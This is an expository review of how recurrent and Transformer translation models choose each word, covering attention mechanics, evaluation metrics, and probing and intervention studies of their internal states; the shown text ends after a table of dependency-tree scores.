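# How Recurrent and Transformer Translation Models Decide on Each Word

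## How a sequence-to-sequence model translates a sentence

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one sequence of symbols and outputs another, which may have a different length. In machine translation, the input is a sentence in one language and the output is its translation. The model's encoder produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, in the source sentence. Its decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written.

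Most of the research on how such models work inside concerns two designs. Recurrent models, which became prominent in translation around 2014, go through a sentence in order and carry a running state from token to token. In the Transformer, introduced in 2017, each position gathers information directly from other positions through an operation called attention, instead of relying on a running state. Both designs learn from large collections of sentence pairs, not from written rules such as "*Hund* means *dog*", so researchers have to work out from the trained network what a given word choice depended on.

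### One token at a time

Call the source sentence $x$ and the tokens of the translation $y_1, \dots, y_m$. A translation model gives every possible translation a probability, which it builds up by multiplication:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the source sentence and the target prefix, which consists of the tokens that come before it in the translation. This factorization is the chain rule of probability, so it involves no approximation. But it does limit information about the next word to two sources, the source sentence and the target prefix.

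The last factor in a translation's probability is the probability of an end-of-sentence token. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) required every sentence to end with this token. The decoder predicts it like any other token, and the translation stops there, which lets the model spread its probability over translations of any length. The source sentence also has one, usually as the encoder's last input.

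The German sentence *Sie hat das Sonnensystem gezeichnet* means *She has drawn the solar system* or *She drew the solar system*. It cannot be translated word by word. *Sie* can mean *she*, *they* or a polite *you*, and only the verb form *hat* shows that it means *she* here. The participle *gezeichnet* comes last in German, but its English equivalent is the second or third word. The noun *Sonnensystem* becomes two words in English.

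That noun is also a problem for the vocabulary. Early neural models typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and a rare compound could easily fall outside it. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this with byte pair encoding, an old compression technique. The procedure starts from single characters plus an end-of-word mark, counts all adjacent pairs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats, so frequent words end up whole while rare ones stay in pieces. The only setting is the number of merges. On a toy dictionary of *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, four merges are enough to split the unseen word *lower* into *low* and *er*. The paper gives *Sonnensystem* as one of its examples of a word that a translator could translate from its parts.

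Suppose the example sentence comes out as *Sie*, *hat*, *das*, *Sonnen*, *system*, *gezeichnet*, the full stop and the end-of-sentence token. That makes eight tokens for five words. The model works entirely with tokens, so anyone making a claim about words must first rejoin the tokens that belong to the same word.

The decoder produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so translation systems usually use beam search to build a sentence from these probabilities. Beam search keeps a small number of the best prefixes, extends each by every possible token, and keeps only the best again.

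An invented example shows why this helps. After *She*, the model gives *has* a probability of 0.5 and *drew* 0.4, so a program that always takes the most probable token commits to *has*. The next token *drawn* has a probability of 0.5 after *She has*, while *the* has 0.9 after *She drew*. *She has drawn* therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and *She drew the* scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A beam of two would still have the second option. Sennrich and colleagues used a beam of 12. The search is separate from the network, so a wrong word in the output may come from the search rather than the network.

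### The recurrent encoder-decoder

A recurrent network updates a state vector at every token: $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. The function $f$ is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory) or a gated recurrent unit. Both use learned gates to control how much of the old state each update keeps.

In two influential designs of 2014, the decoder received all its information about the source sentence through one vector of fixed size. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, that vector is the encoder's state after the end-of-sequence symbol, and the decoder receives it again at every step. Sutskever and colleagues also used the encoder's last state, but only as the decoder's starting state, so the decoder's own state had to retain whatever it needed for the final word while it produced all the earlier ones. Their networks had four layers of 1,000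 LSTM cells and represented a sentence of any length with 8,000 numbers. The encoder read the source words in reverse order, which put the first source words next to the first target words.

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, so they kept one vector per source token. Their encoder has two recurrent networks, one running left to right and the other right to left. Joining the two networks' states at position $j$ gives a vector $h_j$ that contains information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the tokens near position $j$. The vector for *Sie* can thus contain information about *hat*, which comes after it.

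To write word $i$, the decoder then goes through three steps:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

A small feed-forward network $a$ compares the decoder's previous state $s_{i-1}$ with each source vector and returns a score for each one. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The context vector $c_i$ is the average of the source vectors, weighted by these attention weights. The decoder computes its new state from $s_{i-1}$, the previous target token and $c_i$, and then uses the new state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

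Two details in the formulas matter for interpreting these weights. The score depends on $s_{i-1}$, so the model sets the weights before it picks word $i$. The weights also multiply $h_j$, which is a summary of the sentence centred on a word, rather than the word itself.

Bahdanau and colleagues interpret $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ translates source word $j$, but their own English-to-French example shows that this is only loosely true. When the model translates *the man* as *l'homme*, the choice of *l'* over *le* or *la* depends on the noun, so it helps to put some weight on *man* while generating the article.

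### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Transformer, an architecture in which only attention moves information between positions. Each token starts as a learned vector, 512 numbers long in the base model. The model adds a positional encoding to this vector, a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that differs from position to position. Without it, the encoder would have no access to word order. The vectors then pass through six encoder layers. The decoder also has six layers.

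The central operation is this:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position that gathers information has a query vector, which is a row of $Q$. Each position that provides information has a key vector and a value vector, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. The model computes these vectors by multiplying each position's current vector by learned matrices. The dot product of a query and a key is their score, and the softmax turns each query's scores into attention weights. The output for that query is the average of the value vectors, weighted by its attention weights.

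The $d$ under the root is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the base model, so the model divides each score by 8. If a query scores 16, 8 and 0 against three keys, the division gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first key would get a weight of 0.9997 and the others almost none. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights leave too little gradient for the model to learn from.

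One set of weights per position would force a single compromise about where to attend. So each attention sublayer runs eight attention heads in parallel, every one with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The model joins the eight outputs and multiplies them by a further matrix $W^O$. Written out, that is a sum with one term per head:

$$\text{MultiHead} = \sum_{n=1}^{8} \text{head}_n W^O_n$$

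where $W^O_n$ is the slice of $W^O$ that belongs to head $n$. To switch off a head is to drop one term from the sum. The form of each term also shows why a weight alone is an incomplete measure. What a head passes on is weight times value vector, and a large weight on a tiny value vector moves very little, which is worth remembering when the last source token turns out to draw so much of the attention.

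After attention comes a feed-forward sublayer. It treats every position separately and identically, expanding the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, setting the negative ones to zero, and shrinking it back to 512. Around each sublayer, attention or feed-forward, runs a residual connection, so that the result is

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$$

Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The "$x\,+$" is the important part for interpretation because it carries a position's old vector forward along with whatever the sublayer adds. Information about *gezeichnet* can therefore pass through the whole encoder at its own position even if no head ever gives that position any weight.

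The model uses attention in three places. In encoder self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence, and each token can attend to any other token before or after it. *Sie* can attend to *hat* or to the end-of-sentence token in a single step. In a recurrent network, the same information has to pass through every state in between.

Decoder self-attention works on the target prefix. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. When the model is choosing *drawn*, it can attend to *She* and *has* but not to any later target word. The decoder's input is also one place behind its output, so the position that takes in *has* predicts *drawn*. A plot of decoder attention therefore needs a label showing whether each row stands for the input word or the predicted word.

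Cross-attention connects the decoder to the encoder. Its queries come from the decoder, and its keys and values come from the output of the top encoder layer. Each decoder layer runs self-attention, then cross-attention, then its feed-forward sublayer. The base model has 48 heads each for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention, 144 in all. The decoder gets information about the source sentence only through cross-attention. But by the time it attends to the position of *hat*, six layers of encoder self-attention may have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence.

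### Given prefixes and free generation

The decoder can run in two ways, and the same model can appear to behave differently in each. During training, the target prefix at each step comes from the human reference translation in the training data, a method called teacher forcing. If the reference reads *She has drawn*, the decoder gets *She has* as its prefix even when it would have produced *She drew*. When the model translates a new sentence, it has no reference, so it continues from its own previous output.

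Teacher forcing speeds up learning early in training, as *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) points out, but it creates a mismatch between training and later use. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) explained that one early mistake can put the model in a state unlike any it met in training, where further mistakes are likely. They proposed choosing at random, at every training step, between the true previous token and the model's own guess, and making the guess more likely to be chosen as training went on. *Professor Forcing* (2016) describes the same mismatch in terms of a recurrent network's internal vectors, which drift during free generation away from the region they occupy under teacher forcing.

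Researchers who study a model's internals often use teacher forcing anyway, because it gives every model the same prefixes, allows comparison with human annotation of the reference translation, and, with a Transformer's mask, lets all target positions run at once. But some of the steps will then involve words the model would never have written. If the model's own output was *She drew*, explaining why it gave *drawn* a certain probability after *She has* does not explain that output.

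### Scoring translations and alignments

*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes BLEU, a score that compares a system's output with human reference translations. For each length from one to four words, BLEU measures the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in the references, with a cap on credit for repeats. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty for output that is too short, and papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

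A BLEU score depends on details that papers often omit. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of a single German-English system and got results from 31.2 to 33.0, depending on how he split the text into tokens. A one-point drop after a change to a model is informative if the same people scored both versions in the same way, but a one-point difference between papers may be due only to tokenisation.

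BLEU covers only the output. To check whether attention finds the right source words, researchers compare it with a word alignment, a set of links between source words and the target words that translate them. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, asked annotators to mark unambiguous links as sure and ambiguous ones as possible, the latter mainly for idioms, free translations and function words with no counterpart. With $S$ for the sure links, $P$ for all links of either sort and $A$ for the links a system proposes, the alignment error rate is

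$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Zero is a perfect score. A system loses points for missing a sure link, or for proposing a link that isn't even possible.

Suppose annotators align the words of *Sie hat das Sonnensystem gezeichnet* with those of *She drew the solar system*, leaving out the full stops. They mark five links as sure: *Sie*–*She*, *gezeichnet*–*drew*, *das*–*the*, *Sonnensystem*–*solar* and *Sonnensystem*–*system*. They mark *hat*–*drew* as only possible, because the auxiliary *hat* has no English word of its own.

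The simplest way to get an alignment from attention is to link each target word to the source word with the highest weight. Suppose this gives *She*–*Sie*, *drew*–*hat*, *the*–*das*, *solar*–*das* and *system*–*Sonnensystem*. Three of the five links are sure and four are at least possible, so AER = 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.30. If the annotators had left out the possible link, the same attention would have scored 0.40. AER therefore depends on annotation style, much as BLEU depends on tokenisation.

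A model with a poor AER can also still translate well. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) notes that attending to context words instead of the aligned word may well help the translation. In the example, the model could reasonably attend to *hat* while deciding on the tense of *drew*.

### Attention, states and interventions

*SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a visual debugging tool, describes a case that shows how widely different kinds of evidence can differ. The paper's German-English model translated *Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird* as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", omitting the word *dark*.

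The attention weights looked fine, with a very high weight on *dunkel* just after *gets*, where *dark* belonged. The encoder's vector for *dunkel* looked fine too, since the nearest vectors from the training data mostly came from similar uses of the word. But the next-token probabilities put *to* barely ahead of *dark*, and the beam search never picked *dark*. When the user forced *dark* into the translation at that point, the rest came out right. Someone who saw only the attention weights would have guessed that the model had translated *dunkel*.

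The model computes attention weights as it translates, so examining them takes little extra work, and Vaswani and colleagues printed pictures of them for single heads. The weights show exactly how a head divides its attention among positions. If a weight is zero, the head took nothing from that position. A high weight is much weaker evidence that the word at that position influenced the translation, because the vector there may by then contain mostly information from other words, the value vector may be small, and later layers may not use the head's output.

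Researchers examine a model's internal states to find out what information is available for it to use. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether a token is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about that property, though the translation model may not use it. A powerful probe can also learn much of the task by itself, so researchers need to compare its accuracy with a baseline, such as the same probe trained on the raw token vectors.

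Attribution is more directly tied to the output because it scores each input token, in the source or the target prefix, by its influence on one particular prediction. For example, the score can be based on how steeply the probability of *drawn* changes with small changes to each input vector. Unlike a single attention weight, this score can account for the whole path through the network, including residual connections. But there are many attribution methods, and they may disagree because each makes its own simplifying assumptions about how to divide credit among inputs that act together.

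Ablation directly tests whether a model's output depends on a component, such as a head, a value vector or a source token. The researcher removes or alters the component and measures the change in the output, either in BLEU over a test set or in the probability of a single word. If the output changes, it depended on the component in that model, but the test doesn't show what the component contributed. Some of the damage may also come from the ablation itself, because setting a head to zero produces vectors that did not occur in training. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The head may contribute nothing, or another head may supply the same information, and the researcher has to remove both to tell which is true.

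## What recurrent translation models store and where they attend

### The state after the last token

In the first recurrent translators, the last input token mattered because the decoder received only the state after it. This end-of-sentence token is the same in every sentence, so it adds nothing specific, but the state after it had to hold everything that came before. If a later update overwrote what the state held about *Sie*, the decoder had no other way to get it. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of interpretation methods, mentions this risk of "forgetting" very early words.

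As this setup would suggest, the order in which the encoder reads the words made a large difference. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the source sentences of their English-French model, BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6 and perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 5.8 is equivalent to an even choice among 5.8 words.

Reversing the source sentence doesn't bring words closer to their translations on average. Take three source words *a b c* with translations α β γ, and ignore the end-of-sentence token. In normal order the network processes *a b c* α β γ, so every word is three steps from its translation. In reverse it processes *c b a* α β γ, and the distances are one, three and five. The mean is still three, but *a* and α are now adjacent. Sutskever and colleagues believe the network learns such short links easily and that this helps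 it learn the rest, though they say they have no complete explanation.

The reversed models did much better on long sentences, although the researchers had expected reversal to help with the early part of a translation and hurt the later part. They took the result as a sign of better memory use. They showed the gain in a controlled comparison of models trained with each reading order, but their explanation for it is a conjecture, and they didn't measure what either model's state retained about early words.

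Sutskever and colleagues ran a few phrases through the encoder and plotted the final states in two dimensions. The phrases clustered by meaning, even when their meaning depended on word order, and switching between active and passive voice moved them fairly little. The states therefore contained information about word order, at least for those phrases.

### One vector per source token

Attention removed the need to fit the sentence into one state. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by training fixed-vector and attention models on the same English-French data, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with up to 50. The fixed-vector models scored 13.93 and 17.82 BLEU, and the attention models scored 21.50 and 26.75. Even the attention model trained only on the shorter sentences beat the fixed-vector model trained on the longer ones. The fixed-vector scores dropped sharply as test sentences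 got longer, while the 50-word attention model showed no drop even on sentences of 50 words or more.

One test sentence defines a doctor's "admitting privilege" and ends with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The fixed-vector model translated it correctly as far as *medical centre*, but ended with *en fonction de son état de santé*, "based on his state of health". This is fluent French and keeps the idea of health, but it loses the original meaning. The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

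The equations of the two designs are very close. If the context vector $c_i$ is fixed to the last state of the left-to-right encoder, the attention model becomes the older one. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the encoders also differed. The attention model's encoder read the sentence in both directions, with 1,000 units for each, while the fixed-vector encoder had 1,000 units in total.

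But a fixed vector can evidently hold a long sentence if the network is big enough and training goes well. A single reversed LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues, which had no attention, scored 30.59 on the same test set, while the best attention model from Bahdanau and colleagues reached 28.45 after extra training. The LSTM was a large network with a bigger vocabulary, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the two designs, but its translation quality declined only slightly on the longest sentences.

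Attention did not completely solve the problem of translating long sentences. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, sorted test sentences by length and compared an English-Spanish attention model with a phrase-based system, the older statistical kind of translator. The neural model was better overall but worse on sentences of 60 or more subword tokens. At 80 or more tokens it was much worse, mainly because its output was too short, with a length ratio of 0.859, against 1.024 for the phrase-based system.

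### Keeping track of length

To predict the end-of-sentence token at the right step, the decoder needs some record of how much it has translated. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) attributed this record to a group of hidden units, or neurons, in a recurrent encoder-decoder. Each unit is a single number in the state vector.

A single unit could track how much of the translation remains. Suppose its value falls by about the same amount at every source token, so that when the encoder finishes, the value reflects the length of the sentence. If the value then rises as the decoder writes, its distance from the starting value is roughly the amount still to come, and the end-of-sentence token can become likely as that distance approaches zero. Training can produce such a counter without anyone designing it, because every translation in the training data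 ends somewhere and a model that tracks length makes better predictions.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, found similar units in the encoders of models with attention. In one English-Spanish model, a token's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance of neuron 464 and 88% of the variance of neuron 342. The token's identity accounted for only 10% and 8%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because the two properties overlap. Full stops, for instance, tend to come last.)

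These figures are correlations. One can estimate a token's position from neuron 464, but that doesn't establish that the decoder uses the neuron to decide when to stop. Testing that would require changing the neuron's value and checking whether the translation became longer or shorter.

Even a perfect counter wouldn't guarantee translations of the right length, because beam search compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Koehn and Knowles found that quality fell once the beam got too wide, mostly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The highest-scoring translation may even be empty. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) give two reasons for this in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*.

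One reason a model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a correct one is label smoothing, a training method that keeps the model from becoming fully confident in the correct word. The loss of confidence compounds over a sentence. If a model gives each of 30 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.04, so an empty translation is more probable if the end-of-sentence token has a probability of 0.05 at the first step. The other reason is that all translations end with the same token. This makes the token very frequent, and some of the probability it gets at the end of long sentences carries over to the first position.

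### Source syntax in the encoder's states

A sentence's grammar is harder to store than its length. The encoder receives a string of words with no parse tree, but information about which noun is the subject or whether a clause is passive would help the decoder. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) developed two methods for detecting syntax in the encoder, both local (concerning individual words and their surroundings) and global (concerning the whole sentence). They found that the encoder picks up some kinds of syntax as a by-product of learning to translate but misses others.

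Their translation model had no attention, and they argued that attention makes no difference to the syntax a model learns. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) contrast this claim with a study by Belinkov and colleagues (2017) of what each layer contains, in which an encoder trained with attention encoded parts of speech better.

The gaps in syntax may come from recurrence itself. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compares the encoders of recurrent translators with recurrent networks trained directly on syntax and with a probabilistic context-free grammar parser, which builds trees from explicit rules. The parser was less accurate overall, but it often did well on sentences where both kinds of recurrent network did badly. Direct training on syntax did not close the gaps, which suggests that they reflect a limit on what recurrent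 networks can learn, and not just that translation training doesn't require the missing syntax.

All of this is evidence about what one can read from the states, which leaves open whether the decoder uses it.

### Finding important neurons without labels

Bau and colleagues went further and changed the states, but first they had to choose which neurons to change. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find properties that someone thought to label. To rank neurons without labels, they assumed that separately trained models tend to learn the same useful features, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another model is probably important.

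They trained 18 models on United Nations documents, three each for English to Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three that simply reproduced their English input. Each was a two-layer LSTM with attention and 500 neurons per layer, and each of the three saw a different 500,000 sentences. The simplest of their rankings scores neuron $i$ of model $m$ by its best match anywhere else:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

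Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the values of two neurons over the same words. A stricter version finds the neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of those correlations, which favours neurons with counterparts in every model. A third method tries to predict the neuron's value from another model's whole state. The fourth ranks directions in the state space, each a mixture of many neurons.

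To check the rankings, they ran the encoder as usual, set some neurons to zero at every source position, and had the decoder translate from what remained. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Erasing five of the top directions lowered it by 15. This intervention is evidence that translation quality depended far more on the highly ranked neurons than on the others. It doesn't show what any single neuron contributed, because the top 50 included both position neurons, such as 464, and neurons for particular words.

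Of the four methods, those that compare neurons one to one mostly found information about position, while those that combine neurons mostly found the identity of the current word. Bau and colleagues conclude that position is simple enough to fit in a few neurons and that information about a word is spread across many.

Some neurons had an identifiable grammatical role. Most models had a neuron that distinguished words inside brackets or quotation marks from words outside. In an English-Arabic model, one neuron was mostly positive on present-tense verbs such as *recognizes* and negative on past-tense verbs such as *published*. It was also negative on *held*, so it wasn't just responding to the ending *-ed*. But it was weakly positive on the nouns *videos* and *punishments*, presumably because they end in *s*.

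That tense neuron had close counterparts in the French models, with correlations of magnitude 0.48 to 0.69. In the models that only copied English, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.33. A model needs to distinguish a verb's tense to choose the French form, but not to copy the English verb. The correlations were also fairly low for Chinese, which has no explicit tense marking.

### Changing tense, number and gender

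If the decoder uses a tense neuron, changing its value should change the tense of the translation. Bau and colleagues tested this on English-Spanish. For this experiment they did use labels: they tagged the sentences automatically and picked the neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word. Then they encoded the source sentence, replaced the neuron's value at the word in question, and ran the decoder. The new value was

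$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average for the property the word has, $\mu_2$ its average for the property they wanted, and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. With $\beta = -1$ the neuron gets exactly the average value for the wanted property. More negative values overshoot it.

| Change | Neurons altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
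| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

A change counted as a success if an automatic aligner linked the source word to a target word with the wanted property. For tense, many of the failures were partial. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 820 became present and only 85 stayed past, while 311 had no tensed counterpart. At the highest success rate, the change lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

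This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only one number between the two translations. For tense, altering a single encoder neuron changed the decoder's choice of verb form in about two thirds of cases. When the model translated *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities* into Spanish, the verb came out as *apoyó* (supported) with the neuron left alone, *apoyaba* (was supporting) with it set to −3, and *apoya* (supports) with it set to 0.

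Some of these results call for caution because the changes to the neuron were so large. An LSTM's output values lie between −1 and 1. A value in that range produced the Spanish present tense, but to get the present tense in other languages, Bau and colleagues set the neuron to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, values the encoder could never produce. Those three examples show that the decoder responds to the neuron, but not that the neuron controls tense within its normal range.

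Number and gender were harder to control, and changing more than five neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suspect that information about them is more spread out. Their examples suggest that gender was also hard because a Spanish noun's gender is fixed, so the model can't make *partes* (parties) masculine without replacing it with another noun, in this case *partidos*. Large changes could also destroy the meaning. At the highest settings for number, *The interested parties* became the singular *Gran útil* ("great useful").

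### Comparing attention with word alignments

None of these interventions changed the attention weights. Most early work on those weights tested whether they were highest on the words a human would call the source of the translation. Koehn and Knowles compared the weights of ready-made recurrent models from the University of Edinburgh with the output of fast-align, a statistical alignment program. They counted how often the source word with the highest weight was the one fast-align had chosen, and measured how much of the total attention fell on the words fast-align had linked.

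| Direction | Highest weight agrees | Attention on aligned words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

Five of the six translation directions look similar. In the sixth, German to English, attention was almost never on the aligned word. In the plotted example, every link was off by one position. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation.

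The encoder's design makes such a shift possible because the vector at each position also contains information about the neighbouring words. Training rewards the model for producing the right output word but not for attending to the right position, so a model could learn to get a word's meaning from a neighbouring vector. It is unclear whether that happened here, because the comparison covers only the attention weights and not what the decoder took from the vectors.

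The language pair doesn't explain the shift either. Ghader and Monz trained German-English models, and the attention in one of them agreed far better with human alignments. They compared two types of attention on 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. In the simpler type, the model computes the weights for each word without a record of where it attended before. In the other, called input-feeding, the decoder receives its previous output, including the last context vector, as input to the next step.

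The simple type had an alignment error rate of 0.60 and the input-feeding type 0.37, not far from the 0.31 of GIZA++, a standard alignment program. The input-feeding model also translated those sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85. These results suggest that better-aligned attention may improve translation.

The conclusion does not hold across different kinds of words. The input-feeding model placed 68% of its attention on the aligned source words when producing nouns, 49% when producing verbs, and 54% over all words. Yet it predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average. Attention away from the aligned word tended to go with worse predictions for nouns, but this link was weak for verbs.

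Ghader and Monz parsed the German sentences to see where the other half of a verb's attention goes. They found that 16% of it went to adverbs, including negation, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Much of this makes sense, because an auxiliary such as *hat* bears on the tense of the English verb, and a subject or object can settle which meaning of a verb is right. Punctuation is harder to explain this way, and it also got the largest share of the stray attention for nouns, 16%.

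Ghader and Monz also claim that translating verbs requires attending to other parts of the sentence. Their data don't establish this, because they didn't alter the attention weights. Verbs could also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to attention. Forms such as *is* and *has* are very common, and the model was given the preceding words of the reference translation when predicting each word, which often narrows down the next verb. Their results do suggest that low agreement with human alignments is a poor sign of a bad translation, at least for verbs. Forcing attention onto the aligned words during training could therefore improve the translation of nouns but worsen that of verbs, which is how Ghader and Monz explain the mixed results of earlier attempts.

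### Relevance scores for both sides

Another limitation of attention weights in these models is that they cover only the source sentence. If the model wrote a word mainly because of the words it had just written, the weights would still sum to 1 over the source. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to recurrent models with attention to score source words and earlier target words together.

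The method works backwards through the network's arithmetic. It starts from a neuron $v$ in any hidden state and divides its value among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If one input added 6 and another added 2, they get three quarters and one quarter. The procedure then divides each of those shares among the neurons one step further back, and so on to the word vectors. For a neuron $u$ somewhere along the way, this gives

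$$R(u, v) = \sum_{z \in \text{OUT}(u)} w_{uz}\, R(z, v)$$

where $\text{OUT}(u)$ contains the neurons that $u$ feeds directly and $w_{uz}$ is $u$'s share of what went into $z$. A word's relevance therefore adds up all the paths by which it reached the state, through attention, through the encoder's recurrence or through the decoder's own earlier states.

Ding and colleagues used the scores to interpret hidden states and analyse translation errors. The scores come from dividing up a single, unaltered run of the model, and the resulting shares can be negative or greater than 1. For example, if two inputs contribute 6 and −4, the total is 2 and their shares are 3 and −2. A high score on an earlier target word is a good reason to suspect that the word caused an error, but testing this requires changing the word and running the decoder again.

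## How far encoder attention reaches in lower and higher layers

Researchers often describe trained Transformer encoders as handling local dependencies, meaning relations between nearby words, in the lower layers and long-range dependencies in the higher layers. The design of the encoder doesn't require this division, since even the first layer can connect any two tokens.

### Four patterns seen by eye

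The claim goes back to *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato and Tiedemann, 2018), which trained models from English into Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Each model had six encoder layers of eight heads. The training data ranged from about 200,000 sentence pairs for Turkish to 51 million for Czech. The models used whole words instead of subword tokens, which made them easier to compare with annotated text.

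There were too many heads and layers to study a plot of each, so Raganato and Tiedemann concentrated on high attention weights that they could interpret by eye. In all the models, they found four patterns, in which a word attended to itself, the previous word, the next word, or the end of the sentence. More heads attended to the word itself in the first layer, and attention moved to the neighbouring words and the end of the sentence in later layers. They inferred that the model handles local dependencies in lower layers and long ones in higher layers.

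This evidence comes from visual inspection. Raganato and Tiedemann didn't measure distances or report how many heads in each layer showed each pattern. Their observations also fit the inference poorly. Attention to the previous and next words is still local, even in the later layers. Only attention to the end of the sentence reaches far, and it goes to the same place from every word, so it doesn't pick out the distant word that a given word depends on. A more modest reading is that many first-layer heads gather little information from other words, and later heads gather more.

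Vaswani and colleagues had already published some examples of long-range attention, all from layer 5 of 6. In one sentence, many heads connect *making* to the distant words that complete the phrase *making ... more difficult*. In another, two heads attend very sharply from the word *its*, apparently to resolve what it refers to. These examples are good evidence that some heads in a high layer attend to specific distant words. But they were selected, and without matching examples from the lower layers they can't show a difference between layers.

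*Convolutional Self-Attention Networks* (2019) cites Raganato and Tiedemann for a separate claim, that lower layers capture surface and lexical information while higher layers learn semantic information. It gives this as the reason for letting tokens in the lower layers attend only to a fixed window around themselves. Raganato and Tiedemann used probes to study what kind of information each layer holds, but that doesn't settle how far attention reaches. A word's meaning may depend on the word next to it, and its grammar on a word further away. In *Sie hat das Sonnensystem gezeichnet*, for example, the auxiliary *hat* is three words away from its participle, *gezeichnet*.

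### Building trees from attention weights

Raganato and Tiedemann ran one quantitative test on the attention weights, comparing them with dependency trees. A dependency tree links every word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In *there is also an economic motive*, the root is *is*. The word *motive* depends on *is*, and both *an* and *economic* depend on *motive*.

To get a tree from an attention head, they treated the sentence as a weighted graph, with words as nodes and attention weights as link strengths. They took the root from the human annotation, because the weights don't indicate which word it is. An algorithm then found the maximum spanning tree, the tree with the highest total weight among all those that start at the root and include every word. Linking each word to its highest-weighted partner wouldn't reliably produce a tree, because two words could be linked to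 each other in a loop cut off from the rest.

They did this for every head on 1,000 English sentences from news and Wikipedia. They scored the trees by unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which is based on how many words a tree attaches to the right word.

| Source of the tree | UAS |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.1 |
| Left-branching baseline | 10.39 |
| Right-branching baseline | 35.08 |
| Best attention head | 38.87 |
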